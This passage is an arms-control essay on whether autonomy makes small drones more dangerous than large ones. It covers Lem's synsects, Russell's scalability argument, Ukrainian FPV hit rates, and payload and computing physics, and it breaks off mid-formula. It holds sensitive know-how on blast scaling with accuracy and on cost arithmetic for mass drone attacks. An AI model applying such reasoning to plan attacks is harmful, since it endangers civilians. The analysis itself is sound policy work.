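# Are small intelligent machines more dangerous than large ones?

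## The claim and how to test it

Small intelligent machines are mobile devices, up to about two metres across, that sense their surroundings and act towards a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include a quadcopter that finds its own way through a building, and small ground robots and boats can also qualify. Large intelligent machines include uncrewed tanks, full-sized aircraft and ships with the same abilities. Computer scientists, arms-control researchers and military analysts disagree about which are more worrying. Some think intelligence makes small machines dangerous in a new way, because people can build them in great numbers, hide them easily and send them out in groups that nobody could properly supervise. Others think a small machine stays weak and short-ranged however intelligent it is, and that large ones will do the serious damage. Most of the argument so far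 concerns weapons, so most of the examples here do too.

### From Lem's insects to Russell's million weapons

*Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1983), is an early and thorough statement of the first view. It is fiction, written as a review of an imaginary military history from 2105. The essay appeared in English in 1986, in the collection *One Human Minute*.

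Lem's argument starts with the rising cost of weapons. A warplane of the First World War cost about as much as a good car, and a comparable one of the Second World War cost as much as thirty. By the end of the century a stealth bomber costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and at that rate each superpower could afford only twenty to twenty-five new planes over the next eighty years. The price of machine intelligence, however, falls so far that a handful of circuits grown by engineered bacteria costs no more than a handful of corn. Armies begin to replace their soldiers when the rising cost of weapons crosses the falling cost of machine intelligence.

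Lem's engineers give up on imitating the human brain and copy the simpler intelligence of insects. His model is a wasp that paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, checks it for damp and ants, drags the cricket inside and lays an egg on it. The wasp understands none of this, but Lem credits it with the command of a situation, skill, care and enterprise that most human jobs, including soldiering, require. He calls the engineered version "artificial instinct". More intelligence might even be a handicap in battle, because a soldier wants to live, whereas a bee will sting even though the sting kills it.

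The story's soldiers then shrink to "synsects", synthetic insects that are insignificant alone and fight only as a mass. Lem reasons from the extinction of the dinosaurs, which insects survived almost unharmed, that the more destructive a weapon is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it. Self-guided missiles would find large robots at once. Officers lose their posts because no human mind can inspect an army of synsects, let alone command it. Countries can no longer tell an attack from bad luck, because a hurricane or a cattle disease might be sabotage and a captured synsect can't be questioned.

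Lem had explored part of this idea earlier in his novel *The Invincible* (1964), in which tiny automata rule a planet because they run on sunlight and a smaller body needs less of it. The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles observes in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* that they win through swarm behaviour, without superior intellect.

None of this is evidence. Lem made up the bacteria, and some of his devices, such as the cloud of uranium dust that gathers into a bomb over its target, are fantasy. The essay is useful because it puts so many of the arguments for worrying about small machines into one story, and because most of them don't depend on the machines being both small and intelligent. An uncrewed tank can't be questioned either, so that problem comes from the missing crew, not from size. In Lem's account, synsects survive a nuclear blast because they are small,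 and a metal pellet with no intelligence would survive it just as well. Even the crossing curves give small machines an advantage only if the rest of a tank stays expensive, because cheap intelligence would make the tank's control system cheaper too.

The non-fiction version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. *Robots in war* (Russell, 2016) defines a weapon as scalable if its impact grows just by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable, because a million rifles need a million soldiers and a state to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them, so if they are also small and cheap, terrorists and other non-state groups could hold a weapon of mass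 destruction.

### What counts as small, intelligent, or a swarm

Manufacturers, defence agencies and civilian bodies classify uncrewed aircraft differently. *Survey of the Status of Small Armed and Unarmed Uninhabited Aircraft* (2021), by the physicists Pilch, Altmann and Suter of TU Dortmund University in Germany, uses size alone. Size here means length, wingspan or rotor diameter, or the width over all the rotors for a multicopter. An aircraft up to 2 m is small, and one up to 0.2 m is very small. The physicists chose these limits because aircraft below them typically have much less endurance, range, armament and payload (the mass a machine can carry beyond what it needs to move and steer). It is therefore unsurprising that aircraft classed as small tend to be weak in these respects. The same limits can be used for ground robots and boats, though the reasons for them come from flight.

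The word "drone" covers both small and large machines. The Turkish Kargu-2, an armed quadcopter used in Libya in 2020, measures 0.78 m and is small. *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles* (Altmann and Suter, 2023) points out that the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia has fired at Ukraine, has a wingspan of 2.5 m and is therefore large. Large machines usually cost a lot and come in limited numbers, but Russia imported the Shahed in high numbers.

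In May 2021 the Dortmund database held 152 types of aircraft, 24 of them armed. None of the armed types was in the very small class (under 0.2 m), the one closest to Lem's insects. A year later the World Economic Forum (2022) reported that only quadcopters of about 50 cm could carry the processing and power needed for full autonomy, but that special low-power chips could bring the size down to a few centimetres. Both sources are several years old and electronics shrink quickly, but much of the fear about palm-sized weapons began before anyone had fielded them.

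Intelligence here means the ability to sense, decide and act towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. It does not require consciousness or anything like human thought. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell compares it to a chess program, which people write and start but which then picks its own moves in positions they have never seen. Lem's wasp is intelligent by this definition, and so is the Israeli Harpy, which patrols an area and attacks only radars. Intelligence is a matter of degree, so "with" and "without" here mean with more and with less.

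A swarm is many machines that adjust their actions to one another, while a salvo is many machines sent at once without coordination. The policy analyst Zachary Kallenborn similarly defines a drone swarm as machines that alter their behaviour through communication with one another. Altmann and Suter judge that the dozens of armed drones Russia sent against Ukrainian infrastructure in 2022 were probably a salvo.

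Many people use "swarm" more loosely. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Defining the Swarm* (2022) reported that NATO's specialists had started work on an official definition but quickly ran into difficulty because different military communities meant different things by the word. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists acknowledges that the distinction is unclear, since one application can now command many drones that never communicate with one another. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an intermediate case in which one operator controls a salvo whose members can respond to some threats automatically.

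Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* instead sets the threshold for a swarm at the point where the drones need no continuous steering and can identify targets by themselves. This is a definition of autonomy, and a hundred drones could meet it without coordinating with each other. If those drones then did great harm, calling them a swarm would wrongly attribute the harm to coordination.

### Three comparisons

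People who ask whether small intelligent machines are more dangerous may have any of three comparisons in mind, and the answers need not agree.

People who make this claim may be comparing a small machine that has intelligence with the same machine without it. The body stays fixed, so any change in danger comes from the intelligence. The size of that change depends on the starting point. Any guidance is a huge gain over an unguided object, but the gain over a remotely piloted drone is smaller because the pilot already supplies the intelligence. Putting the intelligence onboard removes the need for the pilot and the radio link.

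Or they may be comparing a small machine with a large one that is equally intelligent. Altmann and Suter come closest to this when they assess small armed aircraft and missiles against a list of arms-control criteria. They conclude that the small ones raise real concerns but that the concerns "are stronger with their bigger counterparts". Small machines cannot carry a nuclear weapon, and their short range and light payload limit how far they could upset the balance between major powers. But Altmann and Suter also find that small machines are harder to detect and, with room for fewer sensors and less processing, worse at telling a soldier from a civilian. A machine that picks its own targets raises legal problems at any size, and TU Dortmund's summary of the project recommends a ban on autonomous attack "independent of size".

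The third comparison is between one large machine and all the small ones that the same money would buy. Russell argues on these terms in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), where he puts a new M1A2 tank at around $9 million and remarks that there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 each, $9 million would buy 9,000 small machines.

Altmann and Suter's claim that the bigger machine is the bigger concern doesn't contradict Russell's claim that the smaller one is, because they hold different factors constant.

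### The claim is about an interaction

A large intelligent machine could be far more dangerous than a small one and the claim about small machines could still be true. What it asserts is that intelligence *adds* more danger to a small machine than to a large one. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Writing D for danger, the quantity of interest is

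I = [D(small, intelligent) − D(small, not)] − [D(large, intelligent) − D(large, not)]

and the claim is that I is greater than zero. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of harm per machine, with a remotely piloted version as the starting point.

| | Piloted | Intelligent | Added by intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small machine | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Large machine | 50 | 52 | 2 |

Here I is 4 − 2 = 2, so the claim holds, even though the large intelligent machine does about ten times the harm of the small one. If the 52 were 60, intelligence would add 10 to the large machine's harm, I would drop to −6, and the claim would fail. Intelligence would still multiply the small machine's harm by five and the large machine's by only 1.2, so small machines would still appear to gain most when measured by multiples. For deaths and injuries, subtraction is the better guide because a victim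 counts the same whichever machine is responsible. A headline that autonomy makes small drones five times deadlier is therefore not enough to test the claim without a figure for the harm they do without autonomy.

The result changes again when the comparison is at equal price, with 9,000 small machines against one large one. On the same unfavourable numbers, intelligence raises the harm the large machine can do from 50 units to 60, and the harm each small machine can do from 1 to 5. If the owner of the small machines has twenty pilots, who can each fly one at a time, the fleet can do 20 units of harm at once. If the machines need no pilots, all 9,000 can fly, and they can do up to 45,000 units. Intelligence has then added up to 44,980 units for the small machines and 10 for the large one. Most of the increase for the small machines comes from no longer needing a pilot for each, which multiplies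 the harm by 450, while the improvement in each machine multiplies it by 5.

This is roughly what Russell means when he tells Breaking Defense that he is "not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks". Taking the crew out of a tank makes it smaller and cheaper, but nowhere near cheap enough for a government to stockpile a huge fleet in secret or for a terrorist to build one in a garage. If he is right, the interaction is real and probably large. But the arithmetic depends on price, number and the need for pilots, not on size, so a large machine that was cheap enough would give the same result. The 45,000 is also a ceiling that no real attack would reach, since it assumes that every machine arrives, that none attacks a target already hit, and that the other side does nothing.

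### Difference in kind, difference in degree

The stronger form of the claim is that small intelligent machines are a different kind of danger. A large positive interaction isn't enough to show this, because it might only mean more of a familiar problem. The danger differs in kind, rather than degree, only if a safeguard that works on large machines fails on small ones despite any feasible effort, or if a limit on harm disappears.

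Keeping animals out of a kitchen illustrates the difference between a safeguard failing in degree and failing in kind. A closed door stops a dog. A mouse can get under it, but a strip along the bottom and an afternoon spent filling holes will stop most mice, so the difference between the dog and the mouse is one of degree. No householder can seal every crack an ant could use, so the barrier fails in kind against ants. Other safeguards can still work, such as putting the sugar in a jar, and the harm is still limited because the ants can take only the food that is left out.

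Dust, which has no intelligence, also gets under the door, so the door fails because of size. Unlike dust, the ants can find the sugar. Showing that small machines can get past a barrier therefore doesn't show that intelligence makes them more dangerous. To show that, a test must find either that the same barrier stops small machines without intelligence, or that the intelligent ones do harm that mindless ones could not.

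The standard is hard to apply because what is "feasible" depends on who is paying and when. A food factory seals cracks that a household would leave alone. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger turned think-tank analyst, makes a similar point about small drones in the Breaking Defense article. He says jamming, microwaves, nets, interceptor drones and ordinary bullets already work against them, and he expects defenders to spend more as the threat grows. He may be too hopeful, since a countermeasure that stops ten drones may not stop ten thousand. But if a defence is losing on today's budget, we can conclude only that there is a difference in degree.

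## What intelligence adds to a small machine, and what the machine can carry

A small machine cannot lift much, so the damage it does depends heavily on where it delivers its load. Guidance is the most obvious thing that intelligence adds, and for explosives there is a simple rule for how much it helps.

### Accuracy in place of mass

The pressure wave from an explosion weakens quickly with distance. By a standard rule of blast physics, two charges produce the same peak pressure at distances proportional to the cube roots of their masses. If W is the mass of a charge and R is the distance out to which it does some given kind of damage, then roughly

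R = k × W^(1/3)

where k depends on the explosive and on how tough the target is. A charge eight times as heavy reaches only twice as far. Turned round, the rule gives W = (R/k)³, so a weapon that misses by half the distance needs only an eighth of the charge.

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon lands 100 m from its target and needs 1,000 kg of explosive to destroy it from there. A weapon ten times as accurate, landing 10 m away, needs a thousandth of the charge, or 1 kg. Some quadcopters can lift 1 kg, whereas 1,000 kg takes a full-sized aircraft.

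Real weapons miss by a different distance each time. A common measure of accuracy is the radius c of the circle within which half the shots land. If the misses follow a bell curve, equally wide in every direction, the chance of landing within R of the target is

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/c)²)

Here is that chance for the two charges in the example.

| Charge | Damage radius R | c = 100 m | c = 10 m | c = 5 m |
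|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 100 m | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 kg | 10 m | 0.7% | 50% | 94% |

Improving c from 100 m to 10 m raises each weapon's chance of success by about 50 percentage points, and the interaction has to be measured by this difference. In relative terms, guidance matters more for the smaller payload, because the same improvement doubles the heavy weapon's chance and multiplies the light one's by about seventy. The light weapon gains more percentage points only with the next improvement, from 10 m to 5 m, because the heavy one has almost nothing left to gain. These figures measure the chance of hitting one target, not total harm, and the heavy weapon also wrecks everything else within 100 m.

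The rule covers only blast; fragments and armour-piercing charges behave differently. Getting closer also stops helping once a weapon is touching something it cannot break. TU Dortmund's description of the physicists' research project, *Preventive Arms Control for Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, expects ordinary armour to be enough protection in many cases, but says that precise attacks on soft spots such as antennas and sensors could still have significant effects.

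### Hit rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of what guidance does for a small machine. Both sides use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots wear goggles showing the onboard camera's view. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone steers until impact, but with automatic terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the video and software steers the final approach. One such system covers the last 400–500 m, according to Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.

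*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares success rates with and without this guidance. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and manufacturers. The Christian Science Monitor carries an earlier forecast that a Ukrainian official gave to Reuters in July 2024. Euromaidan Press's *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) reports developers' claims. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, gives a count for drones without the guidance in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*.

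| Who reports it | Piloted to impact | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% (forecast) |
| CSIS, main findings | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Frontline operators, interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | – |
| Developers, in Euromaidan Press | – | 80% |
| Jajcay, own team | 43%; 20–30% including missions called off before launch | – |

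Everything in the right-hand column comes from people who build, buy or use these systems, not from an independent count. The 80% figure is somewhat suspect because it was a forecast before anyone reported it as a result.

The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is a factor of 3.5 to 8. Compared with the 30–50% success rate of highly skilled pilots, the factor is only about two, so the guidance helps beginners most. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use systems with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas Jajcay says training a highly proficient FPV pilot can take months.

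Jajcay's list of failures allows a rough check on the claimed 70–80%. Enemy jamming, radio noise that drowns out the link between pilot and drone, brought down 31% of his team's sorties. Jamming by their own side accounted for about 3% more, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%. If terminal guidance had rescued all of these flights and they had then hit as often as the others, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%. If every rescued flight had hit, it would have reached 80%. The claimed figures are therefore possible, but only if guidance cures nearly all of the radio trouble and also prevents some pilot errors. Guidance could not have helped in the roughly 10% of sorties in which the drone reached its target but the charge failed to go off.

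In early 2025, the head of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit told Forbes that his tests of the technology were inconclusive and that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80%, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of the report. By November, a pilot was telling Reuters that he could not have made a 20 km strike on an apparent tank without the software. Hunder (2025) reports this in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, but adds that people in the industry still said the software often needed improvement. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. He dates its large-scale spread to 2025 for quadcopters and 2026 for longer-ranged fixed-wing drones.

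The 2026 evidence is mostly strike counts. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (Wong, 2026) reports that analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May by drones with ranges of 30–200 km. We can't calculate a hit rate without the number of launches, but the count suggests that the guidance works well enough for Ukraine to keep buying it.

A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. The guided drones that CSIS describes usually hit the tank, but they don't reliably hit its weakest point. A large charge might destroy the tank anyway, but a small one often can't, so hit rates overstate how much guidance helps a small drone against armour. They probably overstate it less for trucks, which have no armour.

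### What a small body can lift

Guidance does not increase what a machine can carry, and payload shrinks quickly with size. Halving every dimension of an aircraft cuts its volume to an eighth, and its mass too if the materials stay the same. Altmann and Suter apply the same cube rule to payload. They have both take-off mass and payload for ten armed aircraft 0.2 to 2 m in size. These weigh 1.8 to 15 kg and carry 0.2 to 2.5 kg of weapons, on average 19% of take-off mass. A 15 kg aircraft scaled down to a tenth of its length would weigh 15 g and carry a few grams.

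A small machine's limited payload is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the damage radius of a blast falls only with the cube root of the payload. Payload falls with the cube of the machine's length, so the radius shrinks in proportion to length. A machine a tenth as long carries a thousandth of the charge but needs to get only ten times as close. This does not hold against armour, because a smaller charge must still penetrate the same thickness of steel. Altmann and Suter doubt that payloads of a gram or less would interest armed forces, except for special operations and, in principle, for delivering chemical and biological agents, which treaties already ban.

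The machine also has to stay in the air. A rotor hovers by pushing air downwards, and the least power that a perfect rotor could use is

P = √((mg)³ / (2ρA))

where m is the mass of the aircraft, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air and A is the area that the rotors sweep. Since mass goes with the cube of length and area with the square, the power needed per kilogram goes with the square root of length. An aircraft a quarter as long should need only half the power per kilogram, and if batteries make up the same share of its mass, it should fly for twice as long.

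Real small aircraft need more power to hover than the formula predicts. The Crazyflie, a 27 g quadcopter that many laboratories use for research, has four rotors about 4.5 cm across, for which the formula gives an ideal hovering power of about 1.1 W. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026), a review of drones under 50 g, gives its flight time as around seven minutes and the battery capacity of drones in this class as often less than 250 mAh. A lithium cell of that capacity, emptied in seven minutes, delivers about 8 W, so the real aircraft may draw as much as seven times the ideal.

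Some of that power goes into the air. Viscosity has so much influence at this scale that Zango and Lan compare the air to syrup, and small rotors are inefficient in it. The electronics also use power, and their demand doesn't fall with the size of the aircraft. A 100 mW processor is a trivial load for a 15 kg aircraft and uses a little over 1% of the Crazyflie's 8 W, but an insect-sized machine could not power it. The RoboBee, a flapping robot from Harvard, weighs 80 mg. Even if all of that were an actuator as powerful as insect muscle, about 200 W per kilogram, it would produce only 16 mW.

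Better batteries will help, though probably not by much. Altmann and Suter report that lithium-ion cells went from 90 Wh per kilogram in 1991 to nearly 300 in 2019, which is close to the chemical limit, and that a large American research effort is aiming for 500 with newer designs. At the same battery weight, reaching 500 would lengthen flights by about two-thirds, from seven minutes to twelve for the Crazyflie.

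The table gives figures for real machines. The Crazyflie's mass and flight time come from Zango and Lan, the FPV drone's figures from Jajcay, and the rest from Altmann and Suter, whose product data date from 2021–22.

| Machine | Size | Mass | Endurance and radio range | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DelFly Micro (flapping wings) | very small | 3 g | – | 0.6 g of camera and radio |
| Crazyflie 2.1 (quadcopter) | 9 cm | 27 g | 7 min, 1 km | 15 g |
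| Black Hornet PRS (military helicopter) | 17 cm | 33 g | 25 min, 2 km | cameras and radio; room for a few grams more |
| FPV attack drone | 18–30 cm a side | – | up to about 10 km | up to 1.5 kg |
| Armed aircraft, ten types | 0.2–2 m | 1.8–15 kg | varies by type | 0.2–2.5 kg |

The Black Hornet weighs only slightly more than the Crazyflie but flies more than three times as long, partly because its single large rotor sweeps nearly twice the area of the Crazyflie's four. It is also a finished military product, whereas the Crazyflie is a kit built to accept add-on circuit boards. The FPV drone is two to three times the Crazyflie's size and carries a hundred times its payload, much more than the cube rule predicts. Designers can evidently vary endurance and payload a good deal at a given size, especially if the aircraft doesn't have to come back, but nobody has made a 3 g aircraft that can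 carry a kilogram.

### Computing on a tenth of a watt

A drone of the Crazyflie's size can spare about 5–15% of its power for electronics, or roughly 100–200 mW according to Zango and Lan. An ordinary microcontroller running on that much power can keep the drone level but performs fewer than half a billion operations a second. Specialised chips can do far more within the same power limit. One eight-core design runs a small image-recognition network on 135 pictures a second while drawing 86 mW. The Navion chip uses at most 24 mW to work out the drone's motion from a pair of cameras, at up to 171 pictures a second, but it can do nothing else.

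A few watts are enough to run a different class of computer. Zango and Lan list the Jetson TX2, a computer used on larger drones, at 7.5 W, about as much as the whole Crazyflie uses. Its peak speed is 1.3 trillion operations a second, against 20 billion for the eight-core chip. Their speeds per watt are fairly close, so the small chip is slower because the drone has very little power to give it. The gap in memory is much wider, at 8 gigabytes against 512 kilobytes, or about 16,000 to one. This matters because a recognition network has to be stored before it can run.

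A palm-sized machine cannot supply tens of watts to a computer. If computing takes 5–15% of an aircraft's total power, a 30 W computer needs an aircraft that draws between 200 and 600 W. An aircraft of that size can run several large networks at once and build a detailed three-dimensional map as it flies. Zango and Lan consider mapping this detailed infeasible on board a drone under 50 g.

A computing board's weight limits a small drone more than its power use does. Adding a 4.4 g board to a Crazyflie raises the power its electronics draw by only about 1.5%, but cuts its flight time from about 440 seconds to 340. In 2023, Altmann and Suter expected this penalty to shrink. A high-end smartphone's circuitry then weighed around 24 g, and they cautiously suggested that similar capabilities might fit into a few grams within ten years if somebody paid for a special design.

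According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, narrow, predictable tasks such as locking on to a target can run without much processing power or memory. In terminal guidance, the drone follows a patch of pixels that a human has already chosen, which is far easier than deciding what to look for. This helps explain why cheap FPV drones could follow a target years before anyone could trust them to choose one.

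### From palm-sized drones to robots smaller than a grain of salt

In 2021, researchers showed partial autonomy in a drone about a fifth the size of the smallest fully autonomous quadcopter, which the World Economic Forum put at about 50 cm the following year. Niculescu, Lamberti, Conti and colleagues adapted a neural network called PULP-Dronet to run entirely on a palm-sized drone, which then flew through a narrow, angled tunnel at several speeds (*Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs*, 2021). The network gets its steering cues directly from the camera instead of building a map, which would need far more computing power than the drone has.

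A tunnel with fixed walls is a relatively easy place to fly, however. Zango and Lan, who reviewed work up to 2025, find that drones of this size still cannot reliably avoid obstacles in changing surroundings. They also find that control software trained in simulation often fails in real flight, because simulators reproduce gusts and motor vibration poorly at this scale. Flight time is also limited to seven minutes.

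Programmable machines have become much smaller than any drone. In December 2025 the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced robots measuring about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, smaller than a grain of salt. University of Pennsylvania's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) reports that they swim, can operate for months and cost a penny each. They run on light. Each carries its own computer, senses the local temperature and adjusts its path accordingly, with no wire or magnetic field steering it from outside, according to Penn Engineering's article of the same title. In Michigan Engineering's *World's smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025), senior author Marc Miskin describes them as 10,000 times smaller than earlier autonomous robots.

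These machines barely meet the definition of intelligent used here. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (2025), the paper that describes them, compares their size to that of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, and says that earlier microrobots had to give up on-board computing to get below a millimetre. The new ones have on-board computing in a volume of 0.003 cubic millimetres. If they are as dense as silicon, each weighs about 7 micrograms, so a 15 kg drone weighs about as much as two billion of them.

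These robots are still far from Lem's synsects. They need a liquid to swim in and light to run on, and Lassiter's *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* describes operating them under ordinary laboratory microscopes. Researchers hope to use them to monitor cells and help assemble tiny devices. Computers have shrunk much faster than the machinery for travelling or carrying things, and more computing alone won't give a 7-microgram robot a useful range.

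### Intelligence on board or by radio

A radio link lets a person fly a 33 g helicopter, so it doesn't have to carry a computer to replace the pilot. For most purposes the pilot's judgement is still better than that of any computer that would fit on board, which is why remote control came first and remains common. But the pilot needs, among other things, a fairly clear path to the aircraft. Jajcay describes losing the signal when the drone, up to 10 km away, went behind hills or buildings or flew low. The pilot also needs a free channel. In busy parts of the front, as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and some waited half an hour to take off.

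Delay is another weakness. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds on some links, during which a truck moving at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 m. By the cube-root rule, a 1 kg charge has a small damage radius, so a miss of that size usually means the attack fails.

Armies have tried both to make the drone's radio link harder to jam and to replace it. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes a move from analogue to digital video and to radios that hop between frequencies. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. According to Jajcay, a drone with 10 km of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, and the fibre could snag on obstacles. Fibre defeats jamming without adding any intelligence to the machine. Some of the benefit people credit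 to AI in Ukraine comes from not depending on radio.

On-board guidance works only if the camera has a clear view in usable light, the software can recognise or track the target, and the aircraft can lift the processor. Usually a person must also choose the target first. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian report from August 2026, describes a person marking the target before the software takes over. It quotes an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment who says that all the systems now deployed keep a human largely in the loop. Wong calls drones with autonomous guidance immune to jamming. That is fair for the final approach, but too strong for the whole flight if the pilot still needs a working link to find and choose the target. Losing the link also means that nobody can call off the attack.

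Size affects the choice between radio control and autonomy. A larger aircraft can carry a better radio. The Hornet, one of the longer-ranged Ukrainian strike drones, has a satellite terminal, although UNIAN reports that steep dives can break even that connection. A very small aircraft may have no good alternative to autonomy, since Altmann and Suter expect the battery needed for radio communication to limit how far designers can shrink armed drones. Autonomy would remove that limit. In this case, intelligence adds more to a small machine than to a large one because of its size, rather than its price or the number deployed.

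### Telling one target from another

Small machines are at a disadvantage in identifying the right target because they can carry fewer sensors. A large aircraft can combine radar, laser ranging and several good cameras. Zango and Lan explain that drones under 50 g generally have to rely on one camera, because laser scanners are too heavy and two cameras on a frame less than 10 cm wide would be too close together to judge depth well. Radar also takes up space. Altmann and Suter estimate that a missile body must be about 60 mm across to carry a radar with a detection range of about 200 m.

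Altmann and Suter describe a camera that is a millimetre wide and records 320 by 320 pixels. If it covers a 60-degree view, each pixel spans about 36 cm at a distance of 100 m, so a standing adult is one or two pixels wide and five tall. That is too few for any software to identify the person or what they are holding. A 12-megapixel phone camera with the same view would make the adult about 60 pixels tall, and its sensor, about a centimetre across, would fit on many small drones. But it produces more than a hundred times as many pixels, and the computer that has to process them may have a tenth of a watt of power.

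Reports from the front are consistent with this. The National Guard commander quoted by Euromaidan Press said that a target had to stand out sharply from its background before the software would lock on, which was especially difficult in summer. The same report attributes this to the low-resolution cameras on most FPV drones and mentions trouble following soldiers in woodland. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation. Another expert in the UNN report warns that a drone flying 200 km on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

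None of the hit rates above measures this ability, because in those attacks a person normally picked the target and the software only had to reach it. A machine that hits 80% of the targets people pick for it could still pick the wrong target half the time if it chose for itself.

A small drone can partly make up for a poor camera by flying closer. At 10 m the millimetre-wide camera resolves about 3.6 cm per pixel, almost as good as the phone camera at 100 m. CSIS reports that retraining and better software have raised the distance at which Ukrainian drones recognise targets in combat from 300 m to about 1 km on average. Most of those drones are larger than a Crazyflie and their targets include vehicles, but the trend suggests that poor recognition is a matter of degree and will become less of a handicap as processors improve. Higher resolution alone won't be enough to tell whether a man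 in a field is a soldier, or whether he is trying to surrender, which is also difficult for a large aircraft with excellent cameras.

Poor recognition is a good reason for a law-abiding army not to let small machines choose their own targets, but it is much less reassuring about anyone else. An attacker who doesn't care which people in a crowd get hurt doesn't need to tell them apart, so the cheap camera is already good enough.

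## Many cheap machines against one large one

The limits on payload apply to each machine separately, so a buyer who wants to do more damage can buy more small machines. Russell's worry about small weapons depends almost entirely on this possibility.

### Harm that grows with money

Russell takes the idea of scalability from computing. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he explains that a service is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. For example, Google answers billions of queries a day by adding computers rather than people.

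He argues that a remotely piloted drone needs a trained person who is willing to use it, whereas an autonomous weapon needs nobody to supervise it after launch. The size of an attack then depends on how many weapons the attacker can afford rather than on how many people will take part.

The number of machines that can attack at once is roughly

min(M/a, f × N)

where M is the money available, a is the price of one machine, N is the number of people and f is the number of machines each person can direct. At $500, the price that Choussat (2026) gives for an attack drone, $5 million buys 10,000 of them. Twenty pilots with one drone each can use only 20 at once. If f has no limit, all 10,000 can go.

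The twenty pilots could still use all 10,000 drones in fifty days if each flew ten a day. Autonomy mainly lets an attacker use them all at once, before anyone can react, so it helps someone planning a single surprise attack more than it helps an army in a long war.

Somebody must still charge, program and move the machines. At one minute per machine, a million of them would take nearly 17,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for a hundred people. Russell writes that a million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people", which seems optimistic unless the preparation is automatic too.

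Cheapness can make up for poor reliability. Russell says a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for armed forces, and that anyone worried about failure could send three. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But three weapons running the same software may well fail for the same reason, in which case the second and third add little.

The formula does not include size. The basic Shahed-136, a large machine, flies to coordinates that its crew enter before launch. It needs no pilot, so Russia can already scale up its attacks by spending more. The Shahed has very little intelligence, but that is enough to hit fixed targets such as power stations. Finding moving targets, such as vehicles and people, requires more intelligence on board.

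### A million in a container

In the same essay Russell imagines an armed quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish and suggests that a regular shipping container could hold a million of them. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each machine. A quadcopter 5 cm square and 2 cm thick takes up 50 cubic centimetres, so a million would fit. The Crazyflie, a small quadcopter that laboratories commonly fly, is 9 cm across and about 3 cm high. It takes up nearly 250 cubic centimetres, so a million would need almost four containers.

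Getting the machines to a million people is harder. A Crazyflie that flew in a straight line at 5 m/s for its full seven minutes would cover 2.1 km. A circle of that radius has an area of 14 square kilometres, and in a dense city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, it would contain about 140,000 people, or one for every seven machines. Reaching a million people would require a range of 5.6 km, which takes 19 minutes to fly. Searching for a target would also use up flight time, and many of the people would be indoors. Emptying the container within an hour would mean launching almost 280 machines every second.

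The number of machines that fit in a container is a poor estimate of the number of people they could harm. Better batteries would ease the range problem, though, and an attack on a small fraction of those 140,000 people would still be a catastrophe.

### When the defence runs out of shots

None of this allows for a defence. Suppose n machines arrive, and the defence can engage c of them in the time available, each with a chance p of success. On average, the number that get through is

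L = n − p × min(n, c)

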